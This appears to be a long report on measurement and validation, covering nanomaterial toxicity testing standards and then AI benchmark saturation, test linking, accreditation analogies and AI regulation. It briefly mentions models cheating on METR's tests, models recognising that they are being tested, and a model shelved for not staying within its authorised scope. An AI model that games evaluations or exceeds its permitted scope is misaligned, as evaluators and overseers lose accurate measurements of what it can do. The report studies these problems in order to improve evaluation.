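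As with X-rays, legal requirements came before some of the measurements they depended on. The EU's 2011 definition of a nanomaterial, revised in 2022, covers materials in which at least half of the particles, by number, are between 1 and 100 nanometres. A powder with 60 spheres of 50 nanometres for every 40 spheres of 500 nanometres meets this definition, although the small spheres make up only about 0.15 percent of its mass.

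Someone also has to decide which dimension of an irregular particle counts as its size. Rasmussen and colleagues show that the same powder may or may not qualify as a nanomaterial depending on whether the laboratory measures each particle's narrowest width, its greatest width or the diameter of an equivalent circle. Several metrology institutes that compared measurements of silica particles also found that the term "particle size" does not specify well enough what is being measured, according to Analytik News' *Comparability of particle size measurement in different laboratories* (2016).

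EU rules required cosmetics companies to label nanomaterials from 2013, and the 2018 amendment to the chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2020. The OECD's guideline on particle size came out 11 years after the EU made size the basis of its definition of nanomaterials. Companies had some methods in the meantime, and the guideline collects several methods, each suited to different particles.

Laboratories also needed to test the same material. Batches of one nanomaterial can differ enough to change its toxicity, so in 2009 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre opened a repository that supplies samples from single batches. Most of these samples are "representative test materials", which are homogeneous and stable in some respects but have no certified value for the property a laboratory wants to measure. Laboratories can still use them to check whether their results agree.

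### Eight laboratories and seven materials

The Nano GO consortium, funded by the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, ran one of the first large comparisons of toxicity tests on nanomaterials. Xia and colleagues report that eight laboratories tested zinc oxide, three forms of titanium dioxide and three forms of carbon nanotube (a microscopic carbon fibre). All eight used the same well-characterised materials and the same three types of cell. Two types resembled cells that line the lungs, and the third could be turned into macrophages, immune cells that swallow particles. The researchers exposed the cells to four concentrations, from 10 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, for 24 hours. They then measured cell death in two ways, along with the release of IL-1β, a protein that signals inflammation.

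In the first phase, each laboratory used its own established protocol, and the results varied widely. Only two laboratories found that titanium dioxide nanobelts (long, flat fibres) significantly increased IL-1β. The researchers traced some of the variation to particles that distorted the optical readings. They also found that the chemical used to turn cells into macrophages made many of the cells clump and die.

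For the second phase, the laboratories spun the particles to the bottom of the dish and moved the clear liquid to a fresh plate before reading it. They also prepared the macrophages more gently, using vitamin D3 and much less of the original chemical. After these changes, all the laboratories that reported results found that nanobelts increased IL-1β.

| Test | Reduction in error between laboratories | Reduction in error within laboratories |
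|---|---|---|
| Cell survival (MTS) | 30% | 40% |
| Leakage from damaged cells (LDH) | 13%, not significant | 21%, not significant |
| Inflammation signal (IL-1β) | 74% | 83% |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the 30 percent reduction runs from 5 to 51 percent, so the benefit for the MTS assay could have been small. The new protocol may not account for the whole reduction, because the laboratories were in frequent contact and had gained practice by the second phase.

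The laboratories needed to choose the right cells as well as get results that agreed. The nanobelts were highly toxic to the macrophages but not to the two types of lung-lining cell, so eight laboratories that tested only lung-lining cells could have agreed that nanobelts were harmless. In a companion study on rats and mice, more laboratories found significant lung inflammation from nanobelts than from the spherical forms of titanium dioxide.

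Nelissen and colleagues later found that a detailed protocol does not guarantee valid results. They sent 15 European laboratories the same cells, serum and written procedure for the MTS assay, along with two kinds of polystyrene particle, one toxic and one harmless. Only five completed three valid runs with the harmless particles, and only four with the toxic ones. Common faults included uneven numbers of cells across the wells of a plate, which can result from poor pipetting.

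The organisers then revised the protocol and trained the participants. Each of the six laboratories in the final round produced three valid runs. But the spread in their estimates of the concentration that halves cell survival was 23.0 percent, only slightly below the first round's 26.8 percent. Discarding invalid runs had reduced the first round's spread to 16.9 percent. With so few laboratories, these differences are uncertain, but they suggest that rules for rejecting bad runs improved agreement more than training did. Training presumably helped the laboratories meet those rules.

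Toxicologists often consider a spread below 30 percent reasonable, according to a literature review cited in *Standardization of an in vitro assay matrix to assess cytotoxicity*. That may be good enough for deciding which materials to test further, but it is far looser than the 5 percent limit for radiotherapy doses.

### The OECD's 11 materials

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy countries, publishes the test guidelines that regulators use for chemicals. If a laboratory follows a guideline and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice, participating countries accept its data without requiring a repeat test. Companies therefore don't have to argue for the same method in every country, much as they don't have to argue for a qualified method with every drug.

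In November 2007, the OECD's working party on nanomaterials began a testing programme. The OECD says the programme was meant to verify the test methods by pooling expertise from member countries and others. It covered 11 materials, including silver, titanium dioxide and carbon nanotubes, and about 59 properties and effects. The OECD released the results on 9 June 2015 and concluded that its standard guidelines were mostly applicable to nanomaterials, according to Food Packaging Forum's *OECD publishes nanomaterial safety testing data*.

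The data were harder to use than that conclusion implies. Only some of the experts who assessed the physical and chemical measurements marked studies down for poor reporting, so the assessment left out the experts' validity scores. Regulators also still lacked enough data on some of the materials. Rasmussen and colleagues, four of whom work for the European Commission or the OECD, know of only four published inhalation studies of carbon nanotubes that lasted about 90 days or longer and met OECD standards, and these covered just three types of nanotube.

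Nanomaterial research in general has similar problems. Rasmussen and colleagues cite a review of a large database of research project results, which found that records often omitted how researchers prepared the sample or how uncertain the result was. Without this information, nobody can tell whether two results differ because of the material or the method.

In the OECD's defence, the programme was meant to test methods, not to carry out a full risk assessment of 11 materials. It also gave the OECD a basis for deciding which guidelines to adapt. *Towards harmonisation of testing of nanomaterials for EU regulatory requirements*, a 2023 proposal for further work, adds that a guideline that needs harmonisation is still usable. If regulators rejected every such guideline, companies could not meet some of their legal obligations.

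Laboratories can apply the same test guideline to a nanomaterial and get results that aren't comparable. Two laboratories might follow the same fish toxicity test but disperse the particles differently, so that one tests single particles and the other tests clumps. The OECD published guidance on preparing samples in 2012 and was still working on an update in 2025.

### The Malta Initiative

Writing a guideline takes laboratory work as well as negotiation, and the OECD relies on its member countries to propose and lead the projects. In 2017, while Malta held the EU Council presidency, Germany asked the European Commission's research department for political and financial support to speed up guidelines for nanomaterials, according to *Safety Assessment of Graphene‐Based Materials*. The resulting Malta Initiative is a voluntary network. According to *Pre-validation of a reporter gene assay for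 oxidative stress*, it brought together 18 European countries, several Commission departments and the European Chemicals Agency to make chemicals legislation enforceable.

EU-funded projects have paid for much of the related work. NanoHarmony, which ran from 2020 to 2023, used existing research to help draft guidelines and other documents on eight properties or effects of nanomaterials. NANOMET, a three-year project that began in May 2020, supported the OECD's work on test methods. MACRAMÉ started in 2023 and extends the work to other advanced materials.

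A progress report by the OECD (2025) lists 15 projects completed between 2017 and 2024. Four were new guidelines for nanomaterials, two were updated guidelines on inhalation, and the rest were guidance documents and study reports. The first new guideline, on whether particles stay dispersed in water, came out in the year the initiative began, so the initiative can't have contributed much to it. The other three, on surface area, particle size and how strongly particles repel water, followed in 2022 and 2023. The guideline on water repellence gives regulators a substitute for the octanol ratio.

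Even with this support, including money from the EU, individual projects have been slow. By April 2019, the OECD's working party had agreed to start three more, as the National Law Review reported. Six years later, the OECD was about to publish one of them, a guidance document on testing nanomaterials in water. The other two, on measuring particles in biological samples and on how fast they dissolve in the environment, were still in progress. It is impossible to say how long they would have taken without the Malta Initiative. The OECD says the pace depends largely on what countries can spend on leading projects and providing experts.

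### What is still unfinished

In a 2024 survey for the OECD's progress report, 10 of the 15 respondents (14 countries and the EU) said that the guidelines and guidance did not cover everything they needed. Another 15 documents were in draft. Scientists recognised from the start that inhaling powder is one of the main risks for workers, but the OECD did not expect to finish its guideline on dustiness, or how readily a powder gets into the air, until 2026. It expected to finish its guidance on how nanomaterials change in water in 2027.

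Reference materials are also still scarce. Instruments usually cannot distinguish manufactured nanoparticles from the many natural ones in soil and water, so researchers have not been able to properly check predicted environmental exposure against field measurements. Several important tests on cells or bacteria, including a standard test for genetic mutations, do not work for nanomaterials. A 2026 review, *New approach methodologies for next-generation risk assessment of nanomaterials and nano-enabled products*, describes the OECD's non-animal guidelines for chemicals as successful for particular effects but not as a complete replacement for animal tests.

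For carbon nanotubes, the lack of data has made regulation stricter. When a company wanted to use new nanotubes in electric car batteries, the EPA estimated their cancer risk using data on Mitsui-7, a rigid nanotube and the most potent of those tested in 90-day inhalation studies. The estimate was 2.0 to 6.8 extra cases per million people, above the agency's limit of one. The EPA allowed the new nanotubes, but only in enclosed processes that release none into workplace air. This requirement makes battery production considerably more expensive.

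Rasmussen and colleagues think the new nanotubes were highly unlikely to be Mitsui-7, but the company keeps their properties confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the comparison was reasonable. The EPA also forbids releases to water in almost all of its decisions on carbon nanotubes, because no single type has a full set of acceptable tests on fish, invertebrates and algae. Companies could commission the missing inhalation studies themselves, but many consider them too expensive.

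## Can validated evaluations keep pace with new AI models?

AI evaluators have to measure models that companies keep replacing. Physicists could spend fifty years learning to measure the resistance of copper wire because the wire was much the same in 1910 as in 1860. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 benchmarks into one capability score for each model. GPT-4, released in March 2023, held the top score for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the top model had changed 17 times, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks. The FDA's review targets for a drug development tool add up to 19 months. At that pace, about a dozen models would hold the top score during such a review.

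The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates the turnover, because Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro led for exactly seven weeks in spring 2026 with a score of 157.9, until GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, which was still within the older model's confidence interval (up to 165.5). But the lead kept changing over the summer. By mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, so the leader also depends on the subject.

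### Tests wear out too

Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025. Most of the problem writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who each spent several weeks turning some of their own research into a problem whose answer software can check. Epoch once wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位).

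| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

Two of the problems are public and do not count towards the score. That leaves 41 in the corrected set, so Astra's 97.6 percent means it missed one. Epoch declared the test saturated in September 2026, 14 months after launch, when AI models had between them solved every problem.

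The test was also faulty. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath problems. A month later, Epoch released a new version that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. If all 19 had wrong official answers, a mathematician who made no mistakes could have scored only 62 percent on the original 50 problems.

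METR's time horizon measurements reached the limit of its task suite in the same year. METR estimates each horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures, so it needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for it ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The choice of statistical method also matters more near this limit. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the curve fitting lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but had less effect on earlier ones.

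The benchmarks replacing classic reasoning benchmarks are harder to validate. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual design as text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that experts can finish in several hours, and that experts do better than AI. It calls this design obsolete and proposes giving up at least one of the four features. If tasks take weeks, each run costs more and few people can provide a human comparison. If grading requires judgement, disagreements between graders affect the score.

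MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI built with METR, uses long tasks instead of short ones. A model works alone, for weeks if necessary, to rebuild a real program from scratch. About two weeks after the launch, the best model had already scored 56 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Does every model need a new validation?

Not every new AI model needs a new validation, so it is unfair to compare the seven weeks with the years that validation takes. Hospitals do not revalidate a thermometer for each patient, although they need a different one if a patient's temperature is outside its range. A new model can make an old test unusable by solving nearly every question, or by having trained on the questions. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes saturation to both. A model can also behave in ways the test's designers did not plan for,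 such as the cheating METR found. The earlier validation still holds if none of this has happened.

Many organisations also do not use the newest models. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said in May 2026 that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to evaluate older predictive systems, but that in practice everyone was still deploying them (GovCIO Media, *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). A standard finished too late for the leading model may still be useful to most of the people who need one.

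Regulators and accreditation bodies in other fields approve a procedure along with limits on how it may change, and then check only the changes.

| Arrangement | What stays fixed | What may change | Evidence for each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal flu vaccine | Manufacturing process, type of potency test | Virus strains | Identity and potency of the new vaccine |
| Flexible-scope accreditation | Kind of test, measuring principle | Substances, types of sample, details of the method | The laboratory's own validation, which assessors later sample |
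| FDA change control plan | The device's intended use, the authorised plan | Changes listed in the plan | Tests and pass marks set in advance |

The World Health Organization recommends flu vaccine strains in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one. A manufacturer with a licensed vaccine puts the new strains through its existing process, and the FDA approves the change without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents flu. The European Union used to require a trial of about 100 people for each annual update, which could measure antibodies but was too small to show whether the vaccine prevented illness. It dropped the requirement in the mid-2010s.

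In the standard potency test, a laboratory lets the vaccine spread through a gel containing antibodies, where it forms a ring. The laboratory then compares the size of this ring with one formed by a reference sample of known strength. When a strain changes, the method stays the same, but official laboratories have to prepare and calibrate new reference materials.

An AI test could work much the same way. Its makers would replace the questions each round but keep the mix of topics, the rules for writing questions and the grader. Experts would check the new questions, and frozen models would take each new form of the test to provide its reference scores.

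A vaccine can follow the procedure and still work poorly. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that vaccination reduced the risk of a doctor's visit for flu by 60 percent in the winter of 2010–11 but only 19 percent in 2014–15, when the main virus had drifted away from the strain in the vaccine. The agency could detect the poor match because it measures effectiveness every winter. Similarly, a new set of test questions for AI models can fail to test the abilities that matter, and evaluators would need data from real use to find out.

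A food laboratory is usually accredited to test for named pesticides in named foods. Accreditation with a flexible scope might instead cover any pesticide in fruit and vegetables, as long as the laboratory uses mass spectrometry. When a new pesticide appears, the laboratory validates its method for that substance, adds the test to its list and starts issuing accredited results without waiting for an inspection. The accreditation would not cover an antibody test, which works on a different principle. At later visits, the assessors examine some of the changes and can withdraw the flexibility if the laboratory has handled them badly.

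An AI laboratory with a flexible scope of accreditation for automated hacking tests could replace old tasks with new ones, but it would need separate accreditation for trials with human participants. Deciding which changes are small would be difficult. Chemists have decades of experience judging this, but in AI evaluation, even a change in how a harness preserved a model's memory changed the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points. An accreditation body would probably have to treat most changes to a harness as significant until laboratories had more evidence about their effects.

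Congress explicitly authorised change control plans for medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later. In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

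Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow the company to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the new version only if it still finds at least 92 percent of the strokes in a sealed set of scans. The company would need a new submission to make the program find tumours as well, because that would change its intended use.

The pass mark offers less protection if the company can retake the test. If the sealed set contains 200 strokes, a version with a true detection rate of 90 percent has about a 20 percent chance of reaching the 92 percent pass mark by luck. If the company tests ten such versions and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 90 percent. A plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

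A plan like this could be useful for a qualified AI evaluation. The test's makers could get permission in advance to replace a quarter of the questions each year, provided that experts check every new question and that frozen models' scores stay within an agreed margin after adjustment for difficulty. They would then not have to repeat part of the qualification process after every change. A developer and a regulator could also agree in advance on which changes to a model require which tests. However, a plan covers only foreseen changes, and a general-purpose model may gain abilities that nobody listed.

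Laws can also be worded to leave room for change. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, observe that the EU's AI Act requires evaluation but hardly specifies how to do it. They interpret this as acknowledging that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. The Act avoids that problem, but developers still do not know what evidence is enough.

### How to link an old test to a new one

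GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent on the original FrontierMath Tier 4. GPT-5.5, released seven weeks later, scored about 75 percent on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. These scores do not show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the corrections.

Exam boards have the same problem when they write a new form of an exam every year. They often solve it by repeating some questions, called anchor items, from the old form. Suppose the old and new forms of an AI test each have 100 questions, including the same 40 anchors. Last year's version of a model scored 60 percent on the old form, and this year's version scores 60 percent on the new one.

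| | Anchors correct (of 40) | Others correct (of 60) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model, old form | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| This year's model, new form | 28 | 32 | 60 |

The new model did better on the 40 questions that both models answered, so the other questions on the new form must be harder. In the simple model log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty, a gain in ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every question. If the questions within each group are about equally hard, the calculation is:

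gain on the anchors = (28/12) / (20/20) = 2.33

new model's odds on the old form's other questions = 2.33 × (40/20) = 4.67

Odds of 4.67 to 1 equal a probability of 82 percent, so the new model would get about 49 of those 60 questions right. Adding the 28 anchor questions it answered correctly gives a score of 77 percent on the old form. By the same reasoning, last year's model would score about 40 percent on the new form. With so few anchors and one run of each model, the 77 percent has a standard uncertainty of roughly 5 points.

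The calculation assumes that the difficulty of the anchors relative to the other questions is the same for both models. This assumption fails if the anchors leak. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one but learned the answers to eight anchors in training. It still gets 28 right, and evaluators credit it with 17 points of progress it did not make. They also overestimate the difficulty of the new form, so they will overrate later models that take it.

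Evaluators can look for leaks by comparing a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on questions the developer has not. OpenAI funded the FrontierMath benchmark and has access to many of its problems, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, published by Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 Tier 4 problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the 20 it could not, the opposite of what a leak would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of those it could not. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant, so with this few problems the comparison could miss even a fairly large leak.

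AI evaluators can also link two tests by giving both to the same frozen model. Exam boards cannot do this with a pupil, who would learn from the first test. METR did something similar when it enlarged its task suite. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's time horizon was 55 percent longer on the new suite, while those of two versions of GPT-4 were 35 and 57 percent shorter, so multiplying all the old results by one factor would have been wrong. Linking also stops working when the old model fails every new question, so evaluators have to link each test to the next through models that get some questions right on both. Each link adds uncertainty, as each calibration does in a traceability chain.

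Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* applies the same idea to many benchmarks at once, using models tested on more than one of them to put all the results on a single scale. In simulated data, this method could reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Epoch acknowledges that the scale inherits most of the benchmarks' weaknesses, and that developers can optimise a model for particular tests.

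### Tests that AI helps to write

If new questions take experts weeks, AI models might write or check them faster. In the FrontierMath review, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 screened the problems for errors, and mathematicians then checked them one by one. In the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, two Epoch researchers argue that saturation is less alarming than it looks, partly because AI can help build benchmarks faster.

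A test can give misleading scores if the AI models that write, check and take it make the same mistakes. Suppose one model writes the questions and gets 5 percent of the answer key wrong. If a second model misses 10 percent of those errors, 0.5 percent of the questions remain faulty. But if it was trained on similar data and misses 60 percent of them because it makes the same mistakes, 3 percent remain faulty. On those questions, a third model that also makes these mistakes gets credit for wrong answers, while a more accurate model loses points for correct ones.

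The FrontierMath review may have had a mild version of this problem. A screening model will probably flag a question when its own answer differs from the official one, so it is likely to miss errors it would have made itself. The mathematicians could catch those errors, but only if they examined the unflagged problems as carefully as the flagged ones. Test makers can reduce the risk by using models from different developers, and can estimate it by having experts write part of the test without AI. If models do much better on the AI-written questions than on equally difficult questions written by experts, something is wrong with the AI-written part.

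AI models are also unlikely to write questions about a danger that nobody has described. They can produce many variations on known tasks, which helps against leaks and saturation but not against gaps in coverage.

### What can be validated in advance

Evaluators can validate much of a test before the model they want to measure exists. They can check the grader against experts, find out whether laboratories get the same results, choose the statistical method and decide what action each score will lead to. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test whose grader should also work for much stronger models. The test consists of 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026, which Bloom chose from 652. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof and can do so even if no human has found that proof. GPT-6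 Astra scored 3 percent with a budget of $300 per problem.

Somebody still has to translate each conjecture into Lean's language, and a mistranslation could make a hard problem easy. But mathematicians can check the translations before anyone tests a model. Few other subjects have anything like Lean. For example, no program can check whether advice on growing cells would work.

A test's questions are harder to validate in advance if no model can answer them. El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1 and 10 percent on a new benchmark, so that it lasts. They also cite Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that models three times as good would still score zero. But when every model scores zero, evaluators cannot tell a very hard question from one with a wrong official answer, or estimate how well the questions distinguish stronger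 models from weaker ones. FrontierMath's errors came to light when OpenAI was testing its models on it, and Epoch issued its correction 11 months after the launch of Tier 4. A test designed to last will therefore probably need corrections at about the time it becomes useful.

Evaluators cannot do some checks until they have the model. They need to find out whether the model was trained on the test questions, whether it recognises that it is being tested, and whether a different harness would produce much better results. These checks mostly involve running the model, so a prepared laboratory might finish them in days or weeks.

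Checking whether a score still predicts real-world outcomes takes much longer. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, beginners worked in the laboratory for eight weeks, slightly longer than the median time a model leads Epoch's index. If a similar trial began the day a leading model was released, another model would often have overtaken that model before the trial ended. If earlier trials had established how the benefit to beginners changes with the test score, researchers could use the score to predict a new model's benefit and run further trials only occasionally. The prediction would be least reliable for a model that scored far above all earlier ones, which is also when a regulator would most want it.

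### Slowing the releases

Companies could also give evaluators more time by releasing models more slowly. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

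Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. Later that month, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

Zuckerberg is right that a company can hold back a model without waiting for its rivals. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also did so that month, shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. But a company that delays alone may lose customers to a competitor that tests less, a problem that coordination is meant to ease. Outsiders also cannot easily judge whether the company's tests were good enough, and embedded evaluators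 would help with that.

Some checks need a longer delay than others. A few extra weeks could be enough to test a model in several harnesses and search for leaked questions, but not to recruit beginners and run an eight-week laboratory trial. Embedded evaluators could start while the model is still in training, which would gain some of that time without moving the release date. They would then have to repeat some tests on the finished version, and an agreed change control plan could specify which.

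## Does measurement science mature without a regulator that requires it?

A drug company pays for years of tests because it cannot sell the drug without them. American AI developers face no such requirement, and CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. If the need for approval made the FDA's science possible, better AI tests may achieve little until somebody has the power to demand them.

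### What a veto does for testing

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Because the regulator usually wants more proof than the firm would want for itself, the firm runs more tests and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely than it otherwise would. Drug companies also have reason to behave well for years, because they earn most from their newest products and each of these needs approval.

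The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that regulation can produce knowledge as well as safety. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, emphasises that companies bear the burden of proof. They must show that a product is safe and effective before they can sell it, so they want the FDA to understand the technology. The agency then uses what it has learned in the next review.

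Some evidence for the argument comes from what companies do after approval. The FDA often approves a drug on the understanding that the company will do further studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite an analysis of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments and submitted another eight for review. Some of the missing studies may have needed more than five years, but companies do not leave more than half of their trials unfinished when they need them to be allowed to sell a drug.

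However, a veto alone does not create the science. The FDA's system of phased trials owed much to cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, and to advances in pharmacology and statistics. The veto made companies use methods that others had largely developed. The veto also came late. The 1906 drug law let the government act against drugs only after they were on the market. Review before sale followed in 1938, after a medicine made with an untested toxic solvent killed more than 100 people, and companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962.

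Approval also requires that someone can measure the risk. Regulators know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they have tests and statistics to estimate how often a new one will. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation would yet suit the most advanced AI models, in large part because catastrophic risk has no well-established indicators. Approval also mainly makes a company pay for evidence about its own product. The FDA has had its veto since 1938, but shared tools such as the kidney markers still needed consortia and public money.

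### Buyers and insurers

The cable companies of the 1860s paid for better electrical measurement without a regulator requiring it, because a company that accepted bad wire could lose its whole investment. Government purchasing can create similar demand. AI Now points to FedRAMP, a certification that cloud services need before they can hold US federal data. A company without it can still sell to other customers. A government could also refuse to buy any AI system that lacks a validated evaluation for the intended work.

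Insurers have an even more direct interest, because they pay the claims when they underestimate a risk. Carpenter and Ezell note that disaster insurance supports industries that model the damage from hurricanes and tornadoes. But those modellers can draw on a long record of storms. For many of the worst AI risks, people may be able to list the possible events but not assign probabilities to them. Insurance will probably do more to improve measurement of frequent, modest failures, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong prices, than of rare catastrophes.

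Market demand for measurement is weakest where the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. AI Now observes that the organisation buying an AI system often uses it on other people. An employer may be satisfied with software that wrongly rejects good applicants, because the employer never finds out how well they would have done the job.

Demand can also produce bad measurements if the wrong party pays for them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit ratings. Before 2008, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. Investors relied on the ratings and wanted them to be accurate, but they were not the agencies' customers.

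Trade alone may therefore produce good tests of whether an AI agent can do a company's accounts. It is much less likely to produce good tests of whether a model helps people make weapons, because neither the developer nor its customers would bear most of the harm.

### What the new rules demand

Several recent measures create some demand for AI evaluation, but none of them specifies a test.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable models using "standardised protocols" but does not name any. Until a European standard exists, developers can rely on an approved code of practice. A developer that follows neither has to convince the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. It does not specify how to measure accuracy, leaving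 that to future benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage with the help of metrology authorities. Providers have to declare their accuracy figures in the instructions for use, whether or not anyone has validated the metric.

Illinois went further than other American states in July 2026 by enacting SB 315, which requires large developers of advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York also regulate these developers but do not require such audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the auditor must have technical expertise and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, a redacted report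 must be published within 30 days, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These powers are real, but they have little to do with whether a test is valid. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says the audit covers compliance with the law's section on "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. If a framework relies on a poor test and the developer runs that test as promised, the auditor could report full compliance. The auditor also makes recommendations, and a good auditor might use them to object to the test. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

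Kalkar and colleagues summarise two laws on evaluators that California passed in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency can designate an organisation that shows "expertise, independence, and documented methods". AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. A documented method may still be invalid, and SB 813 does not require developers to use a designated organisation.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but the accord is voluntary.

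| Measure | Method | Who checks | If no valid method exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Standardised protocols", not named | European Commission | Developer follows a code of practice or justifies another approach |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Left to future benchmarks | Usually the provider itself, subject to national authorities | Provider still declares accuracy figures |
| Illinois SB 315 | Auditing standards, no named AI test | Independent auditor; attorney general enforces | Audit of compliance can still go ahead |
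| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Evaluator documents its own | State agency designates or registers evaluators | No developer has to be evaluated |
| White House accord | None named | External auditor | No legal consequence |

Each of these measures may still help indirectly. An auditor who has to sign a public report will want a test that other experts accept, and a legal duty with a set date creates the kind of deadline that Jasanoff considers typical of regulatory science. But a developer can comply with all of these measures without funding any validation studies.

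### Admitting that no method exists

Kalkar and colleagues address the missing methods directly in a November 2026 paper on independent verification organizations, licensed bodies of experts that would assess AI systems against set criteria. A verifier's finding would cover only a particular version of a system in a particular use, a limit similar to the FDA's context of use. A finding about an AI tutor in classrooms would not apply to the same model in a hospital. Before testing began, the verifier would also have to record its methods and the evidence it needed, which would make it harder to choose a favorable test afterwards.

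The paper proposes separating the evaluation criteria that verifiers can already check reliably from those for which no reliable measurement exists. A standards body would set minimum requirements, and further obligations would take effect as methods improved. Verifiers should disclose when they have no validated or sufficiently reliable method for answering a question.

Suppose a state wants to know how often a customer service chatbot reveals account numbers in response to a specified set of requests. A verifier could probably answer that now, after checking the grader's judgments against people's. If the state asks whether a language model would enable a beginner to make a virus, the verifier could report a score on a written virology test, but would have to add that nobody has established how well such scores predict what beginners can do.

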